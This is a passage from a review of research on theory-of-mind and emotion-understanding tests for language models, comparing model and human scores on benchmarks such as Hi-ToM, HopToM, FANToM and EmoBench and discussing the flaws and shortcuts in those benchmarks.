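LLaMA2, a model from Meta, had the opposite problem, a bias towards attributing ignorance. This bias explains why it was the only model to beat people on the original faux pas questions, where the right answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know or remember. When the researchers added stories that implied the speaker did know, LLaMA2 still tended to say that the speaker did not.

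GPT-4's caution did not always lower its scores. Using data from November 2023, Holl-Etten and colleagues tested it on an adult version of the faux pas test, with prompts they had designed to discourage rambling. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy, and on a separate test of story comprehension it scored higher than the adults and adolescents in earlier studies. It still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses. The researchers were considering such models as an aid for autistic people, who they say benefit most from clear answers. For that purpose, hedging could be a fault even when the inference is sound.

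### Same answers or same reasoning?

Much of this dispute came from two different ideas of what it means to have theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation people use to reach them. In their analogy, a program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as one that multiplies, at least for the numbers in the table. Kosinski's results mostly concern the answers, while Ullman and Shapira were asking about the computation, so both sides could be right.

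The distinction also suggests an answer to Kosinski's dilemma. Psychologists sometimes test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not prove that it recognised itself or that the test is useless for animals. Similarly, a false-belief test may be informative about children but misleading about language models, because a child, unlike a language model, has not read thousands of false-belief stories.

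Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation, and recommend tests based on a theory of it, such as the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues. Such a test might train a model on scenes where an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on scenes where the agent can go through a hole in a wall. A model that had learned only about bridges would fail.

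Psychologists don't agree on what people compute when they reason about other minds. Besides inverse planning, Hu and colleagues mention theories that people simulate others by imagining their own decisions, or infer mental states directly from visible cues. People may also sometimes use something like a lookup table. A model that relies on cues may therefore be similar to a person in that respect.

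Hu and colleagues also warn about "training away", in which companies can update a model on the examples that exposed its weaknesses, so that it passes them without reasoning any better. Ullman's popcorn bag test has been public since 2023, so a newer model's success on it is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed, and measuring human performance instead of assuming it would be perfect.

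### Broad test batteries in 2026

By 2026, researchers had moved from single tasks to large batteries of tests. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted or invented 46 kinds of task and wrote 8,513 items in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models with direct prompting, asking each four-option question five times with the options in different orders. Models from 2023, such as Llama 2, scored 45–55%, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Many questions from established tests had become too easy to be useful, and the models averaged 90–100% on them.

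Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language, the areas in which Event2Mind's networks and GPT-3 had struggled. They did worst on perception, which includes imagining a scene from another person's position. Their median score there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Even GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on judging what someone knows from what they have perceived, but 96% on recognising hidden emotions. Children learn to judge what someone knows before they learn to recognise hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language.

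The data do not fully support that conclusion. The models had to answer immediately, which is a particular handicap on questions that require picturing a room from another angle. The researchers also made the items for one spatial task by changing the names of objects in five example layouts, so the task contains few independent tests. They did not give the test to ordinary people, so there is no human score for comparison. They do report how often two trained annotators agreed on the answer, which was always for perception tasks.

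*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did test people, but only eight. Its 591 illustrated stories are based on a set of tasks for children. Readers answer questions in free text at several points in each story, and they get credit only if every answer is correct. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers.

One of the hardest stories is about a boy called Leo. He tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but she does not hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Models had to explain why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. The correct answer is that he thought she had heard him, so he took her to mean that the robots had sold out. Models often answered that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind. Only the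 reader knows this, and Leo would have less reason to be surprised if he knew it too.

The table shows the percentage of stories that people and the best of the seven models got completely right.

| Stories in CoMMET | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| All stories that the text alone is enough to answer, without pictures | 93 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 76 |
| Of these, stories like Leo's | 57 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 25 |
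| All stories that need a picture | 63 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52 |
| Of these, stories about what someone can see | 61 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 69 |
| Of these, stories about what someone intends | 29 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 40 |

Five of the seven models, including GPT-4o from 2024, scored higher than people on the stories that were complete in text. The human scores may understate people's ability, since the volunteers were unpaid and some lost marks for skipping details, reading too much into a story or giving very short explanations. The 25% for stories like Leo's also comes from only eight readings. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models are less accurate than people on written stories in general.

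People still did better than models on stories where a reader has to use a picture to work out what someone can see or intends to do. In one such story, Marie asks her father for the big cookie. He can see the small and medium cookies from where he is standing, but not the large one on the shelf, so he will pack the medium one. Most models chose the large cookie. When the researchers told them that he had packed the medium one and asked why, they answered that the large one might be too big for a snack. These errors may come more from trouble reading pictures than from trouble inferring beliefs, since GPT-5.4 got every text story about what people can perceive right, while people got 88%.

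In August 2026, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues published *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, which used games instead of stories to compare people with models. In the study, 251 people and 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a few models) played two games against computer opponents. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapts to what the player seems to expect, so playing well requires thinking about how one's own choices will affect the employer's next move. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model still earned less than people with this prompt.

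The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three depths. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, and DeepSeek did much worse. GPT-5 did better than people at every depth, and its results improved against the deeper opponents. However, the conditions favoured the models because their prompts included the earlier choices, while people had to remember them and had three seconds to move.

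Sohail and colleagues also tried to identify the computation that Hu and colleagues wanted to study, by checking which mathematical description of a player best predicted the choices of people and of GPT-5. In the employee game, the best description for both was of a player who considers how their own moves influence the opponent's beliefs. It reproduced people's choices well but underestimated how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking. In rock-paper-scissors, the best description for people differed from the best one for GPT-5, although the two predicted GPT-5's moves equally well before the researchers penalised the one for people for its complexity.

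## Controlled tests of beliefs about beliefs

Most of the tests described so far stop at second-order beliefs. To find out how far beyond that models can go, researchers write stories in which they control exactly who sees each event, then ask about longer and longer chains of belief. Two well-known tests of this kind led to very different impressions of GPT-4.

### Hi-ToM and the adult-level claim

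In *HI-TOM*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a program to generate stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test. In one of them, five people enter a workshop where a pear is in a red chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and then Benjamin. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it back to the red chest and leaves last. Outside, Aiden lies to everyone, saying that the pear is in a blue drawer. The prompt includes the rule that characters tend to trust anyone who left the room after they did, so Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe Aiden, but Isabella does not.

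Each story comes with five questions, ranging from where the object really is to a fourth-order question about beliefs. A fourth-order question about the pear might be "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks it is?", and the answer would be the blue drawer. Every question has 15 options, so guessing would be right about 6.7% of the time, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out.

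He and colleagues tested four models, and GPT-4 did best. It answered 58% of the questions correctly with direct prompting and 60% with chain of thought, but its accuracy fell steeply as the order of the questions rose. On a stricter score, which counts an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question about that story right, the models' results fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Some of that fall comes from the scoring, because this score can never rise with the order.

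GPT-4 often seemed to answer an easier question than the one in the prompt. Its fourth-order answers matched its own first-order answers 60% of the time, although the correct answers match only 22% of the time. Asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks a carrot is, it named the green box in one response because Jack had last seen the carrot there. He et al. call this insufficient reasoning depth. They did not test people, so their results don't show whether people would make the same mistakes.

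Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested both people and language models in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work. Each story has ten statements about the characters' mental states and ten about facts, and half of the statements are true. The researchers asked 29,259 people in the United Kingdom to judge one statement each, and some could see the story while they answered. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token.

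Street and colleagues count the respondent's own thinking as a layer, so "Anna thinks Ben is late" is second order for them but first order for He and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of statements about mental states that each group judged correctly.

| Order, as Street and colleagues count it | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
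| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs at the level of adults overall and better than adults at the sixth order. But in their own test, GPT-4's lead at the sixth order was not statistically significant. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people was at the fifth order, where people did better. Three other models, including GPT-3.5, scored between 50% and 59%, where guessing would yield 50%.

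The human scores in the last column are for the majority answer to each statement, and a typical person probably scored lower. Street and colleagues used the majority because a model gives only one verdict per statement. If 60% of people had judged each statement correctly, the column would have shown 100 in every row.

### Counting events instead of verbs

GPT-4 might have done well on these statements because they are easier than their wording suggests. You et al. argue that the number of nested verbs is a poor measure of how hard a question is. They propose instead counting the events a reader needs to answer it, and call this count the effective order.

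To calculate it, take a question with k layers and shorten it to its first person, its first two people, and so on up to the full chain. For each of these chains, find the latest event in the story that settles the answer. If the events are s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the effective order is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|

The effective order can't be higher than k. When it equals k, the question has full effective order.

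The earlier question was about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watch the cake go into the fridge together, that one event determines all four chains, so r = 1.

Now suppose the story continues, with people leaving one at a time:

1. All four watch the cake go into the fridge. Dan leaves.
2. Amy, Ben and Carol watch it go into the cupboard. Carol leaves.
3. Amy and Ben watch it go into the oven. Ben leaves.
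4. Amy, now alone, puts it on the shelf.

| Chain | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | 4 | Shelf |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | 3 | Oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | 2 | Cupboard |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | 1 | Fridge |

The question is the same, but here r = 4. A reader who stops after one, two or three people will give a wrong answer.

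Full effective order does not block every shortcut, though. Dan thinks the cake is in the fridge, so a reader who ignores everyone else's beliefs will still be right. This shortcut fails if Dan, unnoticed, sees Amy through the window as she puts the cake on the shelf. Dan then believes it is on the shelf, but the answer is still the fridge, because Amy doesn't know what he saw. Even then, a reader could reach the right answer by working out only what Carol thinks Dan thinks. You and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish how much reasoning a respondent must do.

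### What the older tests measured

You et al. calculated the effective order of the hardest questions in three earlier benchmarks. One of these, ExploreToM, consists of stories that researchers used a program to generate and that were designed to be difficult for models.

| Benchmark | Highest order | Questions audited | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
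| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four events, and 89 depend on one or two. The question about the pear depends on three. Isabella's own move determines where she thinks the pear is, and Aiden's move determines where she thinks he thinks it is. Aiden's lie determines the answer for both of the longer chains, because Benjamin and Charlotte heard it together and both left before he did. More often, an extra layer adds no new event because the extra person saw the same event as the others, or because people left at different times but nobody moved the object in between.

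The answers often coincide as well. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter chain or the object's real location. (He and colleagues' figure of 22% is lower because it compares the answer only with the belief of the last person named.)

Hi-ToM also has a more basic fault in its answer keys. Its files contain every question twice, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt for chain of thought. The two copies have different answer keys for 138 of the 600 questions. These are 35 second-order, 48 third-order and 55 fourth-order questions, with none at the two lowest orders.

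These contradictions would make even a perfect reasoner seem to get worse as the layers increased. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of a question can match only one of two conflicting answer keys. Its highest possible score over both copies is therefore 100% at first order, about 85% at second order, 80% at third order and 77% at fourth order. This effect is too small to explain why GPT-4 did so badly on the deepest questions, but it makes the decline look steeper than it is.

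The audit of Street and colleagues' statements is more damaging to the claim of adult-level performance at high orders. Street and colleagues' count of orders includes the respondent and also verbs that stand side by side. "Carla believes that Ben is pleased and that Ana is proud" mentions three mental states, but the nesting is only two deep. In the audit, You and colleagues found that the statements at the two highest levels have three or four nested layers, and that the mean effective order at the top level is 2.00. No statement needs more than three events. Some need no inference about nested beliefs, because the story includes an explicit description of what one character thinks about another's thoughts.

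The exact figures for this part of the audit are less certain than those for Hi-ToM because You and colleagues had a language model identify the settling events, and many of the statements concern desires and feelings, for which such events are harder to identify. The audit does not undermine Street and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 and people did about equally well, since both judged the same statements with the same shortcuts available. But the statements do not measure how well either would do when all the layers matter.

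### The limits of adults

Psychologists had found the same problem in tests of people. Earlier experiments suggested that most adults can handle four or five nested mental states. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* that people could often pass such tests by considering only part of the chain. For one true-or-false question with nine layers, 14 of the 16 possible shortened versions had the same answer as the full one.

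Wilson and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which shortcuts usually lead to wrong answers. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box and goes indoors. While their parents and grandmother watch, his sister Mary hides it behind a bush. The wind then blows it under the car, and by the end of the story there are seven places where somebody might think it is. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The answer is the box, because Peter doesn't know what happened in the garden after he left. A reader who considers only where Gran thinks the drawing is will answer "Mum's study", and one who considers only where Dad thinks Gran thinks it is will answer "the kitchen".

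On fifth-order questions, people scored 80% on the older stories but 17% on the new ones, where guessing among the seven options would yield 14%. They could see the text throughout, so poor memory for the story does not explain the result.

In a second experiment, different participants scored 15%. To make success as easy as possible, Wilson and colleagues then offered £10 for a perfect score, suggested using pen and paper, and led up to each fifth-order question with the first- to fourth-order versions. With this help, people scored 45%. Most answered correctly about both stories at the first and second orders, but not at higher orders. Even these scores may slightly overstate people's ability, because someone who followed the chain from Peter and stopped after three or four people would also answer "the box".

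These experiments are small, with about 30 people in each group, but they fit other evidence. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) found that 110 adolescents and young adults did worse at the third to fifth levels of one of the older tests than at the first two. A model that fails a fifth-order question is therefore failing at something most adults don't find easy.

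### HopToM

You et al. wrote HopToM to test models on questions with full effective order. They first decided who would see or learn what, then wrote stories to fit. The characters fail to pay attention, watch in secret, deceive each other, misinterpret what they see or find out late what somebody else knew. The researchers made 100 variants from ten plots and wrote each one as a narrative and as a dialogue. Every text has five main questions, from first to fifth order, and four control questions that a reader can answer by a shorter route. All the questions are open-ended.

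They tested four recent models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also gave three of the stories to 20 people, who could take their time but could not reread a story while answering. The table shows the percentage of main questions each group got right. "Extended thinking" means the models ran as reasoning models.

| Order | Models, direct prompting | Models, chain of thought | Models, extended thinking | People, from memory |
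|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 90.3 | not reported | 58.3 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 62.0 | not reported | 31.7 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 49.8 | not reported | 58.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 | 11.7 |

Under direct prompting, even the best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% at first order to 32.5% at fourth. Extended thinking tripled the average at fourth order. The small rise from fourth to fifth order under direct prompting may be an artifact of HopToM's design. The answers for longer chains depend on earlier events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes get the deepest questions right.

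People scored 33.3% overall. They got 41.7% of the fourth-order control questions right, where a shortcut was available, but only 6.7% of the main ones. Three of the four models did badly on both.

Question format mattered more for one model than the number of layers. When You and colleagues offered seven options instead of asking for an open answer, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the narratives rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, Gemini 3 Flash gained about ten points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost six. All four models saw the same options, which included tempting mistakes such as the object's real location, so clues in the options do not explain why only Claude gained so much. Its low open-ended score may reflect how it handles short open answers as much as what it can infer.

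### Do models lose more accuracy than people?

These results give little support to the claim that models lose more accuracy than people as layers are added. From first to fourth order, the models' average accuracy fell by 53.5 points under direct prompting, while people's fell by 51.6 points from a lower starting level.

Neither comparison is quite fair. People had to rely on memory, which hurt their performance. Direct prompting kept the models from working through the story before answering, although people were free to do so. With extended thinking, which is closer to how a person handles a hard question, the models' drop from first to fourth order was at most 39.5 points, even if they got every first-order question right.

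Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that letting people reread would not close the gap entirely. Their participants had the text in front of them and still scored only 15–17% at fifth order without help, and 45% with extensive help. Models with extended thinking averaged 57.9% on HopToM's fifth-order questions, without multiple-choice options. But the two studies used different stories and blocked different shortcuts. You and colleagues made sure that different events settle the chains that begin with the first person named, while Wilson and colleagues concentrated on chains that end with the last person named. Nobody has yet tested both models and people who can reread on the same stories with both protections.

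There is strong evidence that both models and people become less accurate as beliefs are nested more deeply. If models have a particular weakness here, it appears mainly when they must answer immediately.

### Evidence for the wrong chain

When models get a question about deeply nested beliefs wrong, they often give the right answer to a shorter one. You et al. examined this in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter chain starting with the same person. In the cake story, a model making this error would answer "the cupboard", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is.

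Such a match could be a coincidence, because a story mentions only a few locations. To check, the researchers blocked the question and answer from attending directly to one paragraph at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell.

For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settles the full question typically made the answer more than 100,000 times less probable, while blocking a paragraph that settles one of the shorter chains reduced its probability by less than half. For wrong answers that matched a shorter chain, the paragraph that settles that chain had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, and the paragraph that settles the full question had almost none. In these cases, the models had relied on evidence from the story that answered a different question.

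Each correct answer depended heavily on about one paragraph, even when the question had several layers. This looks more like finding the right paragraph than working out one person's belief after another. Using activation patching, You and colleagues also replaced part of the network's internal activity with activity from another input. They found that, in pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name, information about the changed person travelled directly from that name to the point where the model produces its answer, mostly without passing through the other names. They caution that this does not rule out some internal representation of the intermediate beliefs.

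These two models also relied heavily on shortcuts when answering directly. On main questions of second order or higher, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen 56% when the correct answer matched a simpler one, such as the object's real location or one person's own belief. Both got 10% when it did not. This is some of the clearest evidence that models reach correct answers by shortcuts, but both models are fairly small and had to answer immediately, and people's scores on the control questions show a similar tendency.

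### Letting a program follow the chain

If models go wrong mostly in choosing the evidence, taking that step away from them should help. In a method called HopTrace, the model reads the story once and writes a list of records, each giving the object's location, who learned it, and who knows that they learned it. An ordinary program then answers the questions from the records.

In the cake story, the first record would be that Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all saw the cake go into the fridge together. The last would be that Amy put it on the shelf while Dan watched without her knowing. To answer the fourth-order question, the program starts at the last record and works backwards until it finds one that supports the whole chain from Amy to Dan. It rejects the last record because Amy doesn't know Dan was watching, and the two before it because Dan was absent. It stops at the first record and answers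 "the fridge".

On the main questions about HopToM's narratives, HopTrace averaged 76.6%, compared with 55.2% for chain of thought. Two older methods break a question into parts and call the model more than 30 times per story. They did no better than chain of thought and used at least 20 times as many tokens as HopTrace. Nearly all of HopTrace's advantage was on questions of the third order and above.

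| Order | Chain of thought | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 72.8 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 70.3 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 81.0 |

Accuracy no longer falls with depth after the first order. Extended thinking helps here too. When the models used it to write the records, HopTrace reached 83.2% accuracy at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth.

You and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered:

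- When the records listed who knew about an event but not who knew that they knew, accuracy fell by 23.5 points.
- When the program looked up one person's belief after another, instead of searching all the records afresh for each chain, accuracy fell by 39.9 points.
- When the model applied the rules itself, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash dropped to about 30%.

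The loss of 39.9 points shows why even a careful reader can easily get nested beliefs wrong. In the story of the cake, the tempting method of asking what Amy last saw, then what Ben had last seen by then, and so on back to Dan works only if each person is right about what the others saw. Secret observers and misunderstandings make people wrong about this.

On the 90 questions about the ten basic plots, the program answered 73.1% correctly using the models' records and 100% using records that the researchers had corrected. The second score was perfect partly because the researchers designed the stories around the same kind of record that the program reads. But the difference between the scores shows that the remaining errors arise when the models work out who saw what, and who knew about it, before any question about nested beliefs comes up.

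In HopTrace, a program does the nesting, so it is not evidence that a language model can reason about deeply nested beliefs unaided. HopTrace also handles only definite beliefs about a fixed fact, such as an object's location. It cannot record that Ana thinks Carla is probably fooled by Ben's smile, or that Ben is envious.

### Listing the beliefs behind an answer

Other researchers have tested directly whether models can identify who believes what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) argues that a correct final answer can hide mistakes about the beliefs behind it. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but also answers that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see her move it, so he should assume she still thinks it is in the box.

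OmniToM uses 895 short stories from ToMBench. A model first lists the facts of the story and the relevant beliefs of each character, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It then labels a given list of beliefs, for example by whether each one is true and who has access to the information. OmniToM scores the first task with F1, which is high only if the model lists most of the beliefs in the reference list and few others.

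The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100. It scored 78.5 on plain facts, 52.9 on first-order beliefs and 54.9 on deeper ones. All nine models did worse on first-order beliefs than on facts, but scores did not fall steadily beyond first-order beliefs. In the labelling task, the models were weakest at judging who has access to a piece of information, scoring 56% to 75%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 50%.

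This is consistent with the errors in HopTrace's records. Much of the difficulty lies in working out from events what one person knows about them, which even a single layer of belief requires. However, OmniToM provides little evidence about deep nesting, because only 0.5% of its beliefs are third order and none are deeper.

A model's skill at listing beliefs did not always match its skill at answering questions. Gemma 3 27B ranked second at listing beliefs but correctly answered only 54% of ToMBench's own questions about the same stories, the lowest score of the nine models. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly and still listed an absent character as knowing about an event.

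The absolute scores are not very reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but it scored only 72.9 against lists that people wrote for 21 of the stories. A model that scores 61.6 may therefore be closer to a realistic maximum than it seems. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge which beliefs matched. When they used Llama 3.3 70B instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of the models changed much less.

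### Beliefs in conversation

In most of these stories, a narrator announces who comes and goes and who sees what. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on conversations, where a reader has to keep track of this from what people say. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back and the conversation moves on. The model has read the whole conversation, but it must answer that Kailey does not know the dog's breed.

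The benchmark has 256 such conversations and about 10,000 questions. For each piece of information, it includes six versions of essentially the same question. Some are about what Kailey believes, and are either open-ended or offer two options. Others require a list of everyone who knows the breed, or an answer about each person in turn. Anyone who realizes that Kailey missed that part of the conversation should be able to answer them all. Kim and colleagues say a model has "illusory theory of mind" if it succeeds in one format and fails in another.

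The models of 2023, including GPT-4, did this often. On average they scored more than 70% below people, and chain of thought narrowed the gap, but a large gap remained. After training on some of the conversations, a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, scored above people on individual formats but well below them when it had to answer the whole set consistently. One would expect this result if the model had learned to answer each type of question but not to track who was present.

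The comparison on whole sets was stricter for models than for people. Kim and colleagues gave their human volunteers, graduate students in computer science, only three of the formats because the others seemed redundant for a person, while models had to get five right. A model that answered each format correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about a third of the sets entirely right. The models' inconsistency is real, since the questions depend on the same inference, but the size of the gap between models and people partly reflects the scoring.

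Researchers have since found errors in FANToM too, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses a corrected version to compare reasoning models. The original scores are best read as a description of how models from 2023 failed, not as a measure of how far current models are behind people.

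## Tests of what a person feels and how they see the event

In a false-belief story, the plot determines the right answer. Questions about feelings are harder to score, because two people can go through the same event and feel differently about it. Researchers who test models on emotions therefore have to decide what counts as the right answer. Some rely on psychological theory or a panel of experts, some on the majority view among readers, and some on the person who had the feeling. Models' scores depend partly on that choice.

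### How appraisals separate emotions

Appraisal theorists divide a person's evaluation of an event into several dimensions. *CAREBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, uses five that most versions of the theory share:

- Relevance: how much the event matters to the person's goals, needs and motives.
- Congruence: whether it helps or hinders them.
- Certainty: how clear the situation is, and how predictable its consequences are.
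- Control: how far the person feels able to change the situation or adapt to it.
- Accountability: who or what the person holds responsible.

Suppose a woman borrows her sister's camera for a holiday and comes home without it. What she feels depends on what she thinks happened.

| | She thinks she left it on a train | She thinks a thief took it | She thinks a flood swept it away |
|---|---|---|---|
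| Relevance | High | High | High |
| Congruence | Bad for her | Bad for her | Bad for her |
| Certainty | The camera is gone | The camera is gone | The camera is gone |
| Accountability | Herself | The thief | Nobody |
| Control | She could have prevented it | She can still go after the thief | She can do nothing |
| Likely emotion | Guilt | Anger | Sadness |

Relevance and congruence are the same in every column, so they show only that she feels bad. An observer also needs to know about accountability and control to tell guilt, anger and sadness apart. Certainty would matter if she were still searching her luggage, because she would be less certain and more likely to feel anxious.

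Appraisals can also be mistaken. If she left the camera on the train but believes that someone stole it, she will be angry with the supposed thief. Predicting her emotion requires inferring her false belief, as in predicting where Sally will look for her marble, and then inferring what that belief makes her feel.

### Standard tests of emotional intelligence

Some of the strongest results in the models' favour come from tests that psychologists wrote for people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of these tests to six models, including GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

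| What the test asks | Where the right answer comes from | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone in a situation most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78 | 60 |
| Which two emotions someone feels | Patterns of cues from theory and earlier data | 85 | 67 |
| What someone should do about a bad feeling | Experts | 78 | 52 |
| How to think about one's own troubles at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86 | 56 |
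| How to handle a colleague's or client's emotions | A theory of conflict management | 75 | 45 |

The human scores slightly understate how well adults do on these tests, since most of the people tested were students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 other adults, the average was 62%, still well below the models' scores.

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, because full lists for several of the tests are online. But memorization probably doesn't fully explain their scores. The questions about one's own troubles at work are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them, and the models still led by 30 points on that test. The models also tended to do worse on the questions that people found hard (a correlation of 0.46), which suggests that both were responding to similar cues.

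None of the five answer keys is based on what a real person felt. In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso is fictional, so the key gives the emotion that appraisal theory predicts for someone in his position. A more abstract question on the same test is what a person feels when they reach a goal through their own actions. This is nearly a textbook definition of pride, so a model that has learned the definition can answer without inferring anyone's mental state.

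This kind of key can show that a model has learned which emotions typically go with which situations and which responses psychologists recommend. People need that knowledge too, and the models have more of it than most people. This knowledge works like the prior in inverse planning. A test with one typical answer per situation cannot show whether a model would revise that prior if Alfonso had secretly been fond of his supervisor.

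### Agreement with other readers

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, used the majority view among readers as their standard, and varied the appraisals within each story. Amy, for example, is applying to two colleges. In some versions she wants to go to the local state college, and in others she prefers a private one. She may think that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random. Either college may accept her. Appraisal theory predicts a different emotion for each combination of congruence and control:

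| | She thinks she had control | She thinks she had no control |
|---|---|---|
| She gets what she wanted | Joyful | Grateful |
| She does not | Frustrated | Disappointed |

The researchers then hid one piece of the story and asked readers to infer it from the rest. For example, a reader might learn which college accepted Amy and that she was joyful, then have to infer which college she had wanted. This makes it hard to succeed by linking "rejected" with "sad", because being rejected by the private college is good news if Amy wanted the other one. About 20 people answered each of the 1,280 questions, half of which included a picture of the character's face.

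Gandhi and colleagues scored each person by how often they agreed with the majority of the others, and scored three models against the same majority. When inferring emotions from congruence and control, people agreed with the majority 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 62% of the time. Claude agreed more often than people did on whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) and less often on whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%). Chain of thought raised the models' agreement by about seven percentage points on average.

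The average reader's score of 64% reflects how divided the readers were. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would score 100%. A model that scores 64% picks the most popular answer about as often as an average reader does, which is a good result but leaves room for improvement. A model that scores higher is better than the average person at predicting what most people will say.

The study also found a problem with relying on theory alone. In the stories about safety and surprise, the emotion that theory predicted was the majority's choice only 41% of the time, although people agreed with one another 69% of the time. For instance, theory predicted that someone who expected to be safe, and was, would feel relieved, but a person who never expected danger has little to be relieved about. On questions like these, a model that answers as people do could be marked wrong if the answer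 key is based on theory.

### EmoBench

In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to write questions on which the typical answer is wrong. In one of them, Susan starts crying when she receives a job offer after many rejections. Her mother walks in, sees the tears and runs to hug her. The model must choose whether her mother feels relief, nervousness, anger or delight. Models generally chose delight because Susan had found a job, but the best answer is nervousness because her mother does not know that yet.

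Half of the benchmark's 400 questions test understanding in this way, and a model must identify both the emotion and its cause to get credit. The other half ask for the best response to an emotional problem. GPT-4, the best model, scored 59.75% on understanding and 75.5% on responses in English. It did worst in the category that tests taking another person's perspective, scoring about 50%. Chain of thought made almost no difference to its scores. The average participant did better than GPT-4 on both halves, but there were only 48 participants, split between two languages and two kinds of question. Each answered 30 questions.

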